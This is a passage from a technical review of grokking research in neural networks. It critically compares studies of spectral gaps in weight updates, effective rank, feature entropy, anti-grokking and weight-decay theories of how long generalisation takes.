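More history normally has the opposite effect. An average over the past 30 days registers a change in the weather later than an average over the past 7. A longer window can seem to react earlier, though, if one dates it by its first update. Suppose the loss changes at update 43, the updates change character at update 50, and the gap changes once half of the window consists of new updates:

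| Updates in window | Date of gap change, by first update | Date of gap change, by last update |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 (2 after the loss) | 54 (11 after the loss) |
| 20 | 40 (3 before the loss) | 59 (16 after the loss) |

Dating each window by its first update reverses the order, even though the training is the same. The longer window seems to lead only because it includes later updates. This lead would be useless for prediction, because a window of 20 updates is not complete until 4,000 steps after it starts. A signal dated 200 steps before an event would therefore not be available until 3,800 steps after the event.

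It is unclear whether this explains the reversal, because Xu's definitions date the window by its first update in some places and by its last in another. If the lags use the last update, the reversal must have a different cause. The evidence for the reversal is weak either way. The lag table seems to come from a single seed, and the correlations for windows of 15 and 25 updates have magnitudes of only 0.09 and 0.15. For GPT-2, Xu reports a reversal between windows of 10 and 30, but the comparison uses $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ for the short window and $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ for the long one.

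Xu also ran Granger tests on GPT-2 to check whether the past of one series improves forecasts of another beyond what the other's own past provides. With 10 updates, the loss helped to forecast the ratio $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ far more than the ratio helped to forecast the loss. With 20, only the ratio helped to forecast the loss ($p=0.002$). With 30, each helped to forecast the other. The ratio still helped to forecast the loss after Xu subtracted the part of the ratio that the loss explains ($p=0.018$ with 10 updates and 0.007 with 20).

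That is some evidence that the gap contains information the loss does not. But these tests have the same problem with dates, and they come from one run with about 50 checkpoints. Xu advises caution about the $p$-values and acknowledges that, for GPT-2, measuring the gap has no practical advantage over measuring the validation loss. A fair forecast would use only completed updates and be tested on new runs, as in Howe's tests.

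### AdamW and Muon

The optimiser Muon gives a way to change the spectrum while keeping the model and the data. For each weight matrix, it takes a running average of the gradients, $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, and moves the weights along approximately $UV^\top$. This update has the same singular directions as $M$ but gives them all equal strength. Xu trained the short-story model with both optimisers:

| | AdamW | Muon |
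|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.005 for weight matrices |
| Gap position | 2 | 1 |
| Gap ratio | 10–30 | 3–5 |
| Validation loss | About 1.2 | About 1.2 |
| Accuracy on the codeword task | Above 80% | Above 80% |

Xu calls these results preliminary, and the fivefold difference in learning rate could account for some of the contrast. The finding of two dominant directions for AdamW and one for Muon is also fragile. In the main test of the same model with AdamW, the largest ratio was at position 1 in 56 of the 72 windows, the same position as for Muon. The Muon comparison also tracks single training steps instead of 200-step updates, and momentum alone can create a spectral gap in single-step updates.

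Xu attributes Muon's single dominant direction to the way it equalises singular values. But Muon equalises them within each update of one matrix, whereas the spectral edge depends on how updates compare over time. If Muon applied the same balanced update ten times in a row, each update would have a flat spectrum, but the window of ten updates would have rank 1. Xu acknowledges that the theory's account of how gaps form does not cover Muon.

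If the difference is real, the number of dominant directions and the size of the gap do not determine a model's final performance. Xu's earlier study also suggests this. When Xu replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, the training path went from spanning several directions to being nearly straight, even at the same validation loss.

Accuracy can also fall sharply while the first component's share of the path barely changes. AdamW's $\beta_2$ setting controls how long the sizes of past gradients affect its updates. When Xu lowered it from 0.99 to 0.80, the first component's share went from 68% to 63%, but the best accuracy on the codeword task fell from 95% to 68%.

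Studies of weight matrices also find that the spectrum does not always predict performance. According to *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026), AdamW collapses the rank of the weights and still performs well. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), Muon preserved the rank and outperformed AdamW on a small language model, but AdamW did better on a small image classifier.

Xu suggests that models end up with the same capabilities if their spectral-edge events have the same order and type, even when the spectra differ, but labels this speculation. It would be hard to test without a rule for matching events between different spectra. The theory could yield a narrower claim about timing: for any optimiser, the gap at that optimiser's own position changes just before an ability appears. Similar final losses neither support nor contradict this. One could test the claim with an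 ability that language models acquire fairly abruptly, such as continuing repeated sequences in Howe's experiments.

The two optimisers may instead have the shape of the loss in common. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) probed a 64-million-weight language model along different singular directions and found much the same overall profile at checkpoints from a Muon run and an AdamW run.

### Larger models and other groups

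The largest model in which Xu has measured the gap is GPT-2, with 124 million weights. Xu lists as an open question whether the number of dominant directions stays small in models with billions of weights. Xu estimates that, with random projection and windows of 20 updates, a model with 70 billion weights would require storing only about 200 numbers per checkpoint, so storage would not prevent measurements at that scale.

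Other groups have studied larger models, but they measured the singular values of weight matrices rather than those of recent updates. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found similar changes in the singular values of models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) found that in GPT-2 and LLaMA models, the relative sizes of the singular values settle long before the weights themselves do.

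The closest comparison is *Extra-Merge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which applied principal component analysis to five successive checkpoints from late in the training of models with 124 million to 2 billion weights. The variance among the raw checkpoints was spread over several components. When the researchers replaced each checkpoint with the average of the latest eight, the first component accounted for more than 94% of the variance.

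Averaging would produce such a straight path even from a random walk, contrary to what Zhou and colleagues argue. Successive averages share seven of their eight checkpoints, so each one moves in nearly the same direction as the last. For a random walk with independent steps between checkpoints, the first component of five such averages would hold about 96% of the variance, compared with 65% for five raw checkpoints.

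Zhou and colleagues' better evidence is that moving the weights further along the line lowered the validation loss, which moving them in a random direction would be unlikely to do. This also worked for GPT-2 trained with Muon. In Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion weights, the same method raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 56.9% to 57.5%. They seem to have used that average to decide how far to move the weights, which would make a gain more likely. The experiments suggest that language models keep drifting in a useful direction late in training, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether a gap opens or closes when a model acquires a new ability.

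## Low rank in weights and features, and when it appears

The spectral edge describes how a network's weights change during training. Other researchers have looked for low-dimensional structure in the weight matrices and features themselves, and they disagree about whether it appears before, during or after grokking. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measure and how they decide when the structure appears.

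### Effective rank and spectral entropy

In the ordinary rank of a matrix, a singular value of 0.001 counts as much as one of 100. Effective rank takes the sizes of the singular values into account. For singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$, let

$$p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad \text{effective rank}=e^H.$$

$H$ is the spectral entropy. If all $d$ singular values are equal, $H=\ln d$ and the effective rank is $d$. If only one is nonzero, $H=0$ and the effective rank is 1. Dividing $H$ by $\ln d$ gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1.

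The two spectra below both have an ordinary rank of 4, and both add up to 12:

| Singular values | Shares $p_i$ | $H$ | Effective rank | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 3, 2 | 0.42, 0.24, 0.24, 0.11 | 1.28 | 3.6 | 0.93 |
| 9, 1, 1, 1 | 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.19 | 1.2 | 0.14 |

Some papers compute effective rank from shares of the singular values instead of shares of their squares. This gives effective ranks of 3.9 and 2.3, which makes the second spectrum look much less concentrated than it does with squares.

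Weight decay alone can't change the effective rank of a matrix, because it multiplies every singular value by the same factor, so each keeps the same share of their sum. It lowers the effective rank only if the gradient keeps restoring some directions while others shrink.

### Low rank and the fall in validation loss

The best-known claim about timing comes from Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, mostly with Nanda and colleagues' settings, and followed the singular values of all its weight matrices. When the network grokked, they report, the drop in validation loss coincided "precisely with the onset of low-rank behavior". They also varied the amount of training data and removed weight decay:

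| Data used for training | Weight decay | Generalisation | Weight matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.0 | Sudden and late | Become low-rank as validation loss falls |
| 30% | None | None within the training budget | No low-rank solution |
| 70% | None | Gradual | Follow a similar trend |
| 90% | None | Good | Low-rank from the beginning |

Low rank therefore accompanied generalisation even without weight decay. The network trained on 90% of the data also had larger weights overall than the one that grokked, so in these runs low rank tracked generalisation better than small weights did. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis's doctoral thesis, describes a 12-layer network that groks handwritten digits, a task not expected to produce a Fourier circuit. Its rank also fell as it generalised.

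In a separate experiment, Yunis and colleagues trained a simple network on photographs with either correct or random labels. Both networks fitted their training data perfectly, but the inner layers had a much higher rank with random labels. Memorising unrelated answers seems to take more directions than learning a pattern that many examples share. This makes low rank a plausible sign of a solution that generalises, although it doesn't show that lowering the rank would produce one. Yunis and colleagues also acknowledge that high-rank solutions might generalise.

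The paper plots the singular values beside the loss but gives no rule for deciding when low-rank behaviour begins, so its evidence on timing is less exact than the word "precisely" suggests. Its values for effective rank are also hard to compare between layers of different sizes, because the formula takes $H$ itself, computed from unsquared shares, and divides it by the number of singular values. A flat spectrum therefore scores 0.038 for a matrix with 128 singular values but 0.012 for one with 512.

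### An audit of the timing

*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) disputes the claim that low rank and generalisation coincide. Truong trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks without attention layers, on addition and multiplication modulo 59, and measured the effective rank of the embedding matrix, which holds one 128-number vector for each input symbol. To vary the speed of grokking, Truong held the overall size of the weights at a fixed multiple of the size at which an ordinary run groks. Truong tested nine multiples for addition and seven for multiplication, with six seeds each, and trained for 200,000 steps.

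The embeddings kept losing rank long after the networks grokked, which Truong defines as test accuracy passing 90%. At grokking, their effective rank was typically 3 to 5 times its final value. From grokking to the end, it fell from about 50 to about 7 in the networks that grokked addition fastest, and from about 10 to about 4 in the slowest.

Networks with similar effective ranks at the grokking step can also differ greatly by the end of training. At a weight multiple of 1.05, the effective rank fell from 48 at grokking to 12 at the end, but at a multiple of 1.00 it fell only from 46 to 42. Truong excludes the 1.00 setting from the timing analysis because its networks never reached 100% test accuracy. They still reached about 99%, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that generalisation requires a low-rank embedding.

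The hazard also exists in networks without a fixed weight size. With ordinary weight decay, the median effective rank for addition fell from 37 at grokking to a final value of 18. For parity (whether a list contains an odd number of ones), it fell from 23 to 3. The effect was smaller in one-layer transformers, where the embedding rank at grokking was about 1.3 times its final value.

To measure the delay, Truong dates compression to the first step after grokking at which rank has completed 90% of its remaining fall. By this rule, compression came a median of 18,000 steps after grokking for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, which is about as long as grokking had taken.

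The rule makes some delay inevitable. Suppose the effective rank falls from 50 to 10 over a whole run. If it has already reached 15.2 at grokking, 87% of the fall is over, but the rule waits until the rank is about 10.5. If it is still 40 at grokking, the rule waits only until 13. A positive lag therefore doesn't show that most of the compression came late. The share of the fall that is complete at grokking is more informative, and Truong measured it in three kinds of network:

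| Network | Share of the fall complete at grokking | Rank at grokking relative to final rank |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without LayerNorm | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| MLP | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Transformer with LayerNorm | 0.25 | 3.2 |

Adding LayerNorm alone, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread, moved most of the compression from before grokking to after it. This comparison used few seeds and at most 60,000 steps, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

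One possible reason is that LayerNorm makes the network insensitive to the scale of its embeddings, which might let it answer correctly before they compress. Truong tested this with a prediction fixed in advance. A transformer that normalised only the size of each embedding vector had completed 90% of its compression by the grokking step, close to the 88% without normalisation. Insensitivity to embedding scale is therefore not enough to cause the delay. The control left the later layers unnormalised, so it doesn't rule out a similar effect there.

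These results correct Yunis and colleagues less than Truong suggests, because their claim was about when low rank begins, whereas Truong dates when it is nearly complete. In the transformer without LayerNorm, probably the closest of the three to theirs, most of the compression was over by the grokking step. The audit is more useful for showing that a rank measured at grokking may not describe the finished network. The rank can fall again even after it levels off. In some MLPs with weak weight decay, it stayed at about 22 for a while after grokking, then fell to about 4.

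### Spectral entropy of the features

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, report that a spectral change precedes grokking. They measured features rather than weights, in one-layer transformers learning arithmetic modulo 97. At regular intervals, they recorded the 128 features fed to the output layer for each of 512 training examples, computed the features' covariance matrix, and calculated the normalised entropy of its eigenvalues.

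In ten runs on addition, this entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99%, at step 14,360 on average. This is equivalent to a fall in effective rank from about 44 dimensions to about 19. Entropy at 99% accuracy ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 across the runs, so some networks grokked before their entropy had fallen to 0.609. In a second set of five runs, three networks also grokked above 0.609. These results contradict the claim by Truong and colleagues that 0.609 is a critical threshold that every network crosses before it generalises.

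The reported lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which fires when the entropy drops by more than 0.05 within five successive measurements. The rule fired before grokking in all ten runs. However, the lead is counted to the point where accuracy reaches 99%, so test accuracy may already have been rising when the rule fired. On the composition of permutations, which the networks grokked much sooner, the rule fired before grokking in only five of ten runs.

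The entropy was still falling quickly at the grokking step. It fell by an average of 0.012 per 1,000 steps before grokking and 0.036 per 1,000 steps afterwards. The total fall after grokking was 0.039, which takes only about 1,100 steps at that rate, so these runs must have ended too early to show the kind of late compression in Truong's audit.

The group also used entropy to forecast how long a network would take to grok. The average error was about 4%, but these forecasts were made one step before the event. For an individual run, the 95% prediction interval was about 6,000 steps either way.

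To test whether the fall in entropy matters, they blended each example's features $z_i$ with those of another example in the same batch before computing the loss:

$$\tilde z_i=0.9\,z_i+0.1\,z_{\text{other}}.$$

| Training | Networks that grokked | Average grokking step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Blended features | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Blended features, weight size matched to ordinary runs | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

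They conclude that falling entropy, rather than the size of the weights, is the main driver of generalisation. The third row makes it unlikely that blending delays grokking only by changing the size of the weights. But no run matched the weight size without blending, so the matching itself may have added to the delay.

It is harder to connect the delay to entropy, because blending unrelated examples does not directly affect it. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the original features, the covariance of the blended ones is approximately

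$$0.9^2\,\Sigma+0.1^2\,\Sigma=0.82\,\Sigma.$$

Every eigenvalue shrinks by 18%, so their shares of the total stay the same, and so the entropy doesn't change. Blending does directly mix features that usually belong to a different answer into each example, which could slow learning for many reasons. The paper also reports that blending kept the entropy above the threshold. If so, ten networks generalised without crossing the threshold, so crossing it is not necessary for generalisation.

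### Other early signals

The distributional diagnostic of Wang and colleagues is also an early signal. Although its name includes "spectral", its alarm depends on how badly a linear model follows the network's answer probabilities, not on the rank of any weights or features.

The median warning of 1,068 steps has a wide 95% interval, from 142 to 2,426. Raising the threshold to 20 times the usual error reduced the false alarms from 6 to 3 among the 12 networks that never grokked, but the method then detected only two of the five that did. When the researchers ranked whole runs by their scores, a network that grokked outranked one that did not in about 93% of pairs. This ranking separates the two groups well but does not measure early warning. Replacing the answer probabilities with the network's internal features produced no alarm in any of four grokking runs. The researchers attribute this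 to their method being better suited to single numbers than to long vectors.

Truong's audit cites two more measurements with opposite timing. Sivasankar found that a measure of coordination among Fourier components reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before networks grokked modular addition. Tang and colleagues tracked loops formed by the embedding vectors, such as the circle of numbers in modular addition, and found that test accuracy rose about 1,000 steps before the loops became prominent.

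### A dimension measured from gradients

Ping Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, uses "dimension" in yet another sense. The method takes the gradient at one moment of training and places each weight at a node of an artificial random network, which has nothing to do with the wiring of the real one. Every weight whose gradient is among the largest 10% passes part of it to its neighbours. This can push them over the threshold too, and so start a cascade. Wang counts the resulting updates and repeats the procedure for neural networks of different sizes. If the largest cascade $s_{\max}$ grows with the number of weights $N$ as

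$$s_{\max}\propto N^D,$$

then $D$ is the effective dimension. With $D=1$, ten times as many weights produce cascades ten times as large. With $D=0.9$ the factor is about 8, and with $D=1.2$ it is about 16. Random gradients give a $D$ of about 1.

Rank counts the directions in one matrix at one moment. $D$ is a growth rate across a family of networks, so it is not defined for a single network. $D$ can also rise while every weight matrix loses rank.

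In Wang's first experiment, $D$ rose from 0.90 to 1.20 when small networks learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR has only four inputs, and Wang used all four for both training and testing, so the networks had no unseen inputs to generalise to and the experiment does not involve grokking in the usual sense. The companion paper, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026), uses a held-out test set. In transformers learning addition modulo 59, $D$ fell from 1.12 to 0.92.

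Wang interprets the opposite directions of change in $D$ as convergence on a shared critical value of 1, but they also mean that neither a rise nor a fall is a general sign of generalisation. The crossing is of little use for prediction because the networks that grokked showed no clear crossing in ordinary training time. It appears only after one aligns the runs by their grokking steps.

Wang reports that 100 to 200 epochs before grokking, $D$ already separates the networks that grok from those that don't. But the two groups contained different ranges of network sizes, and $D$ is a slope fitted across sizes. Some networks also grokked as early as epoch 29, so they can't have had a lead of 100 epochs.

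### One fall, several dates

The measurements line up as follows. "Before" and "after" refer to each study's own criterion for generalisation, usually 90% or 99% test accuracy.

| Quantity | Task and model | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination of Fourier components (Sivasankar) | Modular addition | 500–3,000 steps before |
| Poor fit of a linear model to answer probabilities (Wang and colleagues) | Modular addition, two-layer transformer | Median 1,068 steps before, in 4 of 5 runs |
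| Rapid fall in feature entropy (Truong and colleagues) | Addition modulo 97, one-layer transformer | 1,020 steps before, in 10 of 10 runs |
| The same | Permutations, one-layer transformer | Before, in 5 of 10 runs |
| Onset of low rank in all weight matrices (Yunis and colleagues) | Modular addition, one-layer transformer | During the fall in validation loss |
| Cascade exponent $D$ (Wang) | Addition modulo 59, transformers of six sizes | Crosses 1 around grokking |
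| Loops among embedding vectors (Tang and colleagues) | Not the same task and model as Truong's | About 1,000 steps after |
| Near-completion of embedding compression (Truong) | Arithmetic modulo 59, MLP | 17,000–18,000 steps after |
| The same | Addition modulo 59, one-layer transformer | About 27,000 steps after |
| Gap between the top two singular values of the query matrix (Xu) | Brackets and commands, transformers | Still small at grokking, opens afterwards |

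The table has no row for the fall in $g_{23}$ that Xu found in all 12 grokking runs on modular arithmetic, because Xu compared early training with a point after grokking.

Much of the apparent conflict would arise even if everyone had measured the same curve. Suppose a network's effective rank is 50 until step 9,000, then 40 at step 10,000, 25 at step 11,000, 12 at step 20,000, 7 at step 30,000 and finally 5. The network groks at step 11,000. Three correct descriptions of this curve give different timings. An alarm that responds to a sudden drop fires at step 10,000, which is 1,000 steps before grokking. Someone who looks at a plot sees the rank fall as the network generalises. Truong's rule dates compression to step 30,000, which is 19,000 steps after grokking.

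The studies also measured different objects, which don't have to change together. A network can concentrate its features by changing its later layers while its embedding matrix stays the same. Truong cites work by AlQuabeh and colleagues in which the embedding kept roughly the same rank while the first layer and its product with the embedding compressed.

The order of events can still rule out some causes, since a change that comes after generalisation cannot have caused it. Truong's results show that these MLPs did not have to reach their final, low embedding rank before generalising. The fastest of them may not have needed to compress their embeddings at all, since the embeddings had an effective rank of about 50 when the networks grokked, and a 59-by-128 matrix of independent random numbers has an effective rank of about 47. Xu's results for brackets and commands rule out the gap in the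 query matrix as a cause in the same way.

The signals that appear before the jump in accuracy may cause it, or they may be early effects of the solution forming. A network that builds a Fourier circuit concentrates its features on a few frequencies, which lowers their entropy. Truong and colleagues found that the match between the leading feature directions and Fourier waves rose from 0.12 to 0.62 as entropy fell. Entropy may therefore measure how much of the circuit has formed, in which case its fall would precede the jump in accuracy without causing it.

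### Low rank without generalisation

A network can have low-rank features and still fail to generalise. Truong and colleagues trained an MLP on arithmetic modulo 41, and the normalised entropy of its features fell from 0.76 to 0.15, much lower than in any of their transformers that grokked. But its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Its features had almost no match with the Fourier waves that the task requires, so the network had compressed them onto the wrong directions. Truong and colleagues suggest that MLPs lack the bias towards Fourier features that attention provides, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the MLPs in Truong's audit did grok modular arithmetic.

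Networks can also lose the ability to generalise after gaining it. Prakash and Martin (2026) call this anti-grokking in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They trained a three-layer MLP on a small set of handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The paper describes the fall as a return to chance, but guessing among ten digits would give 10%. Test accuracy also collapsed in a transformer that had grokked modular addition.

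To describe the weights, they fitted a power law to the largest eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ for each weight matrix $W$, so that the number of eigenvalues near $\lambda$ falls off as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. A smaller $\alpha$ means that a few very large eigenvalues account for more of the total. In the digit network, $\alpha$ fell throughout training:

| Layer | Before grokking (about 100,000 steps) | Best test accuracy (about 1 million) | After the collapse (about 10 million) |
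|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Second | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The spectrum became more concentrated as the network learned to generalise, and even more concentrated as it lost that ability. Values of the exponent $\alpha$ below 2 imply that the largest eigenvalues dominate, though $\alpha$ is not the same as effective rank. Prakash and Martin regard 2 as the ideal value and anything below it as a sign of overfitting. In the modular-addition transformer, however, $\alpha$ rose when accuracy collapsed, so whether $\alpha$ rises or falls does not identify anti-grokking.

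Their main signal shows how a concentrated spectrum can be harmful. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix to destroy any pattern in its rows and columns, then look for eigenvalues too large for a random matrix. Such an eigenvalue, which they call a correlation trap, usually means that some individual weights are enormous. For example, a 200-by-200 matrix of random numbers of typical size 1 has a largest singular value of about 28. If one entry is 100, the largest singular value is about 100 wherever shuffling puts that entry. A matrix with one huge entry is close to rank 1 without capturing any pattern in the data. In the pair's earlier paper, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), the first layer averaged one trap at peak accuracy and 7.5 after the collapse.

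Weight decay reduced both the number of traps and the loss of accuracy in the digit network, so longer training does not inevitably cause anti-grokking. Anti-grokking still shows that a network can stop generalising while it continues to fit its training data and its spectrum becomes more concentrated.

Deliberately lowering the rank of the weights is a more direct test of whether low rank causes grokking. According to Truong and colleagues, Branton DeMoss and colleagues found in 2024 that penalising the spectral entropy of the weight matrices induces grokking. This is better evidence for a causal role than any of the timings, because the entropy depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values, so the penalty does not work simply by shrinking the weights. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) proposes a similar penalty for networks with normalised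 layers, where ordinary weight decay can shrink the weights without simplifying what the network computes. The penalty is soft, so the gradient can restore any direction the task requires.

That flexibility is useful because which directions remain can matter more than how many. In Jeong and colleagues' permutation experiments, a well-chosen 16-dimensional subspace greatly sped up grokking, while an embedding of far lower rank made generalisation impossible.

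## Theories that derive the delay from training dynamics

Xu measures a gap and checks whether it moves before a network groks. Several other theories start from the training rule and derive how long generalisation should take. Most of them contain slow or dominant directions, but none requires a gap to open before the network generalises. In the simplest case, the gap opens far too early to explain the delay.

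### A slow direction in a model with two weights

Suppose a model with weights $x$ and $y$ gives the answer $xu_1+yu_2$ to the input $(u_1,u_2)$. It has one training example, the input $(1,0)$ with target 1. The test inputs are $(1,-c)$, with $c$ spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, and their target is also 1. An answer counts as correct if it is positive.

The training loss, $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$, does not depend on $y$. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent gives

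$$x\to x-\eta(x-1)-\eta\lambda x,\qquad y\to(1-\eta\lambda)\,y.$$

Let $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.001$, and start from $x=0$ and $y=4$. The fast weight $x$ comes within 1% of its target in about 45 steps. The slow weight $y$ loses only 0.01% of its value per step:

| Step | $y$ | Test loss at $c=1$ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.96 | 7.8 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 2.43 | 2.9 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 1.47 | 1.1 | 0% |
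| 12,800 | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0% |
| 13,900 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 51% |
| 15,000 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 100% |

Accuracy rises from 0 to 100% between about step 12,800 and step 14,800, although $y$ shrinks at the same rate throughout. The test loss has already fallen by 92% before the first test answer is correct. The jump happens because all the test answers become positive at similar values of $y$. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. If a quantity changes steadily and each test example has its own threshold, accuracy is the share of thresholds already passed. The jump is therefore steeper when the thresholds are closer together.

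If $y$ has to shrink from $y_0$ to $y_*$, the delay in steps is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{y_0}{y_*}.$$

Halving the learning rate or the weight decay doubles the delay. The initial size of $y$ matters much less. Starting from 40 instead of 4 adds about 23,000 steps, which makes the delay 2.7 times as long. Without weight decay, $y$ stays at 4 and the model never generalises.

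### When the gap opens in this model

At first, nearly all the movement is along $x$. But the updates to $x$ shrink by about 10% per step while the updates to $y$ hardly change, so $y$ becomes the leading direction around step 50. Soon afterwards $x$ stops moving, every update points along $y$, and the gap after the first singular value is as wide as it can be. The model takes more than 13,000 further steps to generalise. So the delay in this model, unlike in Xu's theory, is not the time a gap takes to form.

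The gap does not determine the length of the delay either. Doubling $y$ at step 1,000 would delay generalisation by about 6,900 steps, even though the training answer would be unchanged and the updates would still all point the same way.

The delay also depends on the choice of test set. If the test inputs were $(1,c)$ instead of $(1,-c)$, the updates would be the same, but the model would answer every test input correctly from the start. Amir proves more generally that the training dynamics alone do not determine whether and when a model generalises. A gap measured from updates therefore can't predict grokking by itself, which is why Xu needs the extra condition about unseen data.

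### The weight-decay clock

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) extends this calculation to any model whose outputs are linear in its weights, trained with squared error on all its data at once. Kim divides the weight space into three parts. Moving the weights in the first part changes the model's outputs on the training data. Moving them in the second, which Kim calls the grokking subspace, changes only its outputs on other inputs. Moving them in the third changes no outputs. Late in training, the slow fall in test loss comes only from the grokking subspace.

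Etienne Boursier and colleagues had already derived a delay proportional to $1/\lambda$ in 2025. Kim adds the effect of momentum, where each step repeats a fraction $\beta$ of the previous one. If weight decay is part of the loss, momentum amplifies it and the delay is proportional to

$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}.$$

If the decay acts directly on the weights, the factor $1-\beta$ disappears, which makes the delay about 20 times longer at the same nominal settings when $\beta=0.95$.

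Kim checked these formulas on a model with 60 weights and eight training examples. Eight directions affected the training answers, 12 belonged to the grokking subspace and 40 affected nothing. Across 36 combinations of settings, the predicted number of steps was within 2.2% of the measured number. The model satisfies every assumption of the theory, so this test confirms the algebra but doesn't show that the theory applies to neural networks.

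In the same model, a dominant direction can be misleading. Weight decay shrinks all 52 slow coordinates by the same proportion, so together they move along a single straight line. But with random initial weights, about 77% of the squared movement along that line is in the 40 directions that do not change any answer. Someone measuring only the updates would find one strong direction and could not separate out the part that matters for generalisation.

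Kim also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 17. It fitted its training data by about step 400 and reached 90% test accuracy at about step 10,500. Kim then varied the learning rate $\eta$, weight decay $\lambda$ and momentum $\beta$ over 27 combinations. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy, the time to reach it was almost exactly proportional to $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$, with a fitted exponent of 1.01. These runs all used the same random seed. The results supported the proposed mechanism less well than the scaling. Kim identified the slow directions at step 2,000, and movement along them died away several times more slowly than the test loss. The relevant directions seem to change as the network learns new features, and a linear model can't represent that change.

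Xu's grokking times also roughly follow this scaling, although Xu used AdamW, which Kim's theorems do not cover. In Xu's fast regime, $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is 1,000 steps, and networks grokked addition at about step 2,900. In the slow regime, it is 200,000 steps, and they grokked at about step 570,000. The delay is about 2.9 times $1/(\eta\lambda)$ in both cases, even though the slower networks had an extra layer. The match is worse in Xu's smallest three-task network, where weakening the decay tenfold made grokking only about six times slower.

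### How weight decay could drive feature learning

In Kim's exact theory, the features are fixed. Pracher and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to derive a similar delay for networks whose features change. They assume squared error, weight decay included in the loss, and a network in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the outputs by a fixed power of that number. For a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, the power is 2.

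In such a network, weight decay keeps the outputs slightly below their targets, so some error remains after training accuracy reaches 100%. For a part of the target with kernel eigenvalue $\Lambda$, the share that remains as error is

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda+2\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay in units that match the loss. With $\lambda=0.5$, the remaining error is 1% if $\Lambda=99$ but 50% if $\Lambda=1$. The error is therefore largest where the current features are weakest.

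This error keeps producing gradients, which keep changing the kernel. For one Fourier component of modular addition, Pracher and colleagues derive

$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt}=2\lambda\left(\frac{q}{\Lambda+2\lambda}-\Lambda\right),$$

where $q$ combines the size of the target component with how strongly its error changes the kernel. The factor $2\lambda$ in front makes the whole process slow when weight decay is weak, and the delay in steps is again roughly proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$.

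But weight decay also limits how far the feature can grow, because $\Lambda$ levels off at $-\lambda+\sqrt{\lambda^2+q}$. With $q=1$, this limit is 0.86 if $\lambda=0.15$ and 0.41 if $\lambda=1$. If the network needs $\Lambda$ to reach 0.5 to generalise, it will eventually do so with the weaker decay but never with the stronger one. The cut-off is $\lambda=0.75$.

Like Xu's theory, this one follows the spectrum of a matrix as it changes during training. But in this theory a network generalises when one eigenvalue reaches a certain size, regardless of its distance from the next eigenvalue.

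Some of the theory's assumptions do not follow from the training rule. The equation treats one Fourier component in isolation and assumes that the remaining error strengthens the corresponding feature.

Pracher and colleagues tested the predictions by training 7,560 two-layer networks and 1,890 small transformers on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. In both groups, the time of the transition was roughly proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. They acknowledge that theories with fixed features also predict this.

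The paper's fit to the boundary between memorising and grokking does not show that features had to grow. The fitted kernel strength rises by only 0.03%, from 0.9282 at the start of the delay to 0.9285 at generalisation. The fit also required multiplying the predicted times by about 25. The paper describes these values as effective parameters, not measurements of the kernel.

In another experiment, which is more informative about features, they trained 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pushed its kernel towards that of an already trained teacher network. These networks first reached 50% test accuracy at about step 13,500 on average, compared with step 20,200 for the others. Early changes to the kernel can therefore make generalisation happen sooner, even when it comes long after the penalty has ended. But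 the teacher's kernel contains information about the solution, and they didn't run a control with a shuffled version of it. The experiment also doesn't show that the error left by weight decay is what normally changes the kernel.

### Tian's three stages

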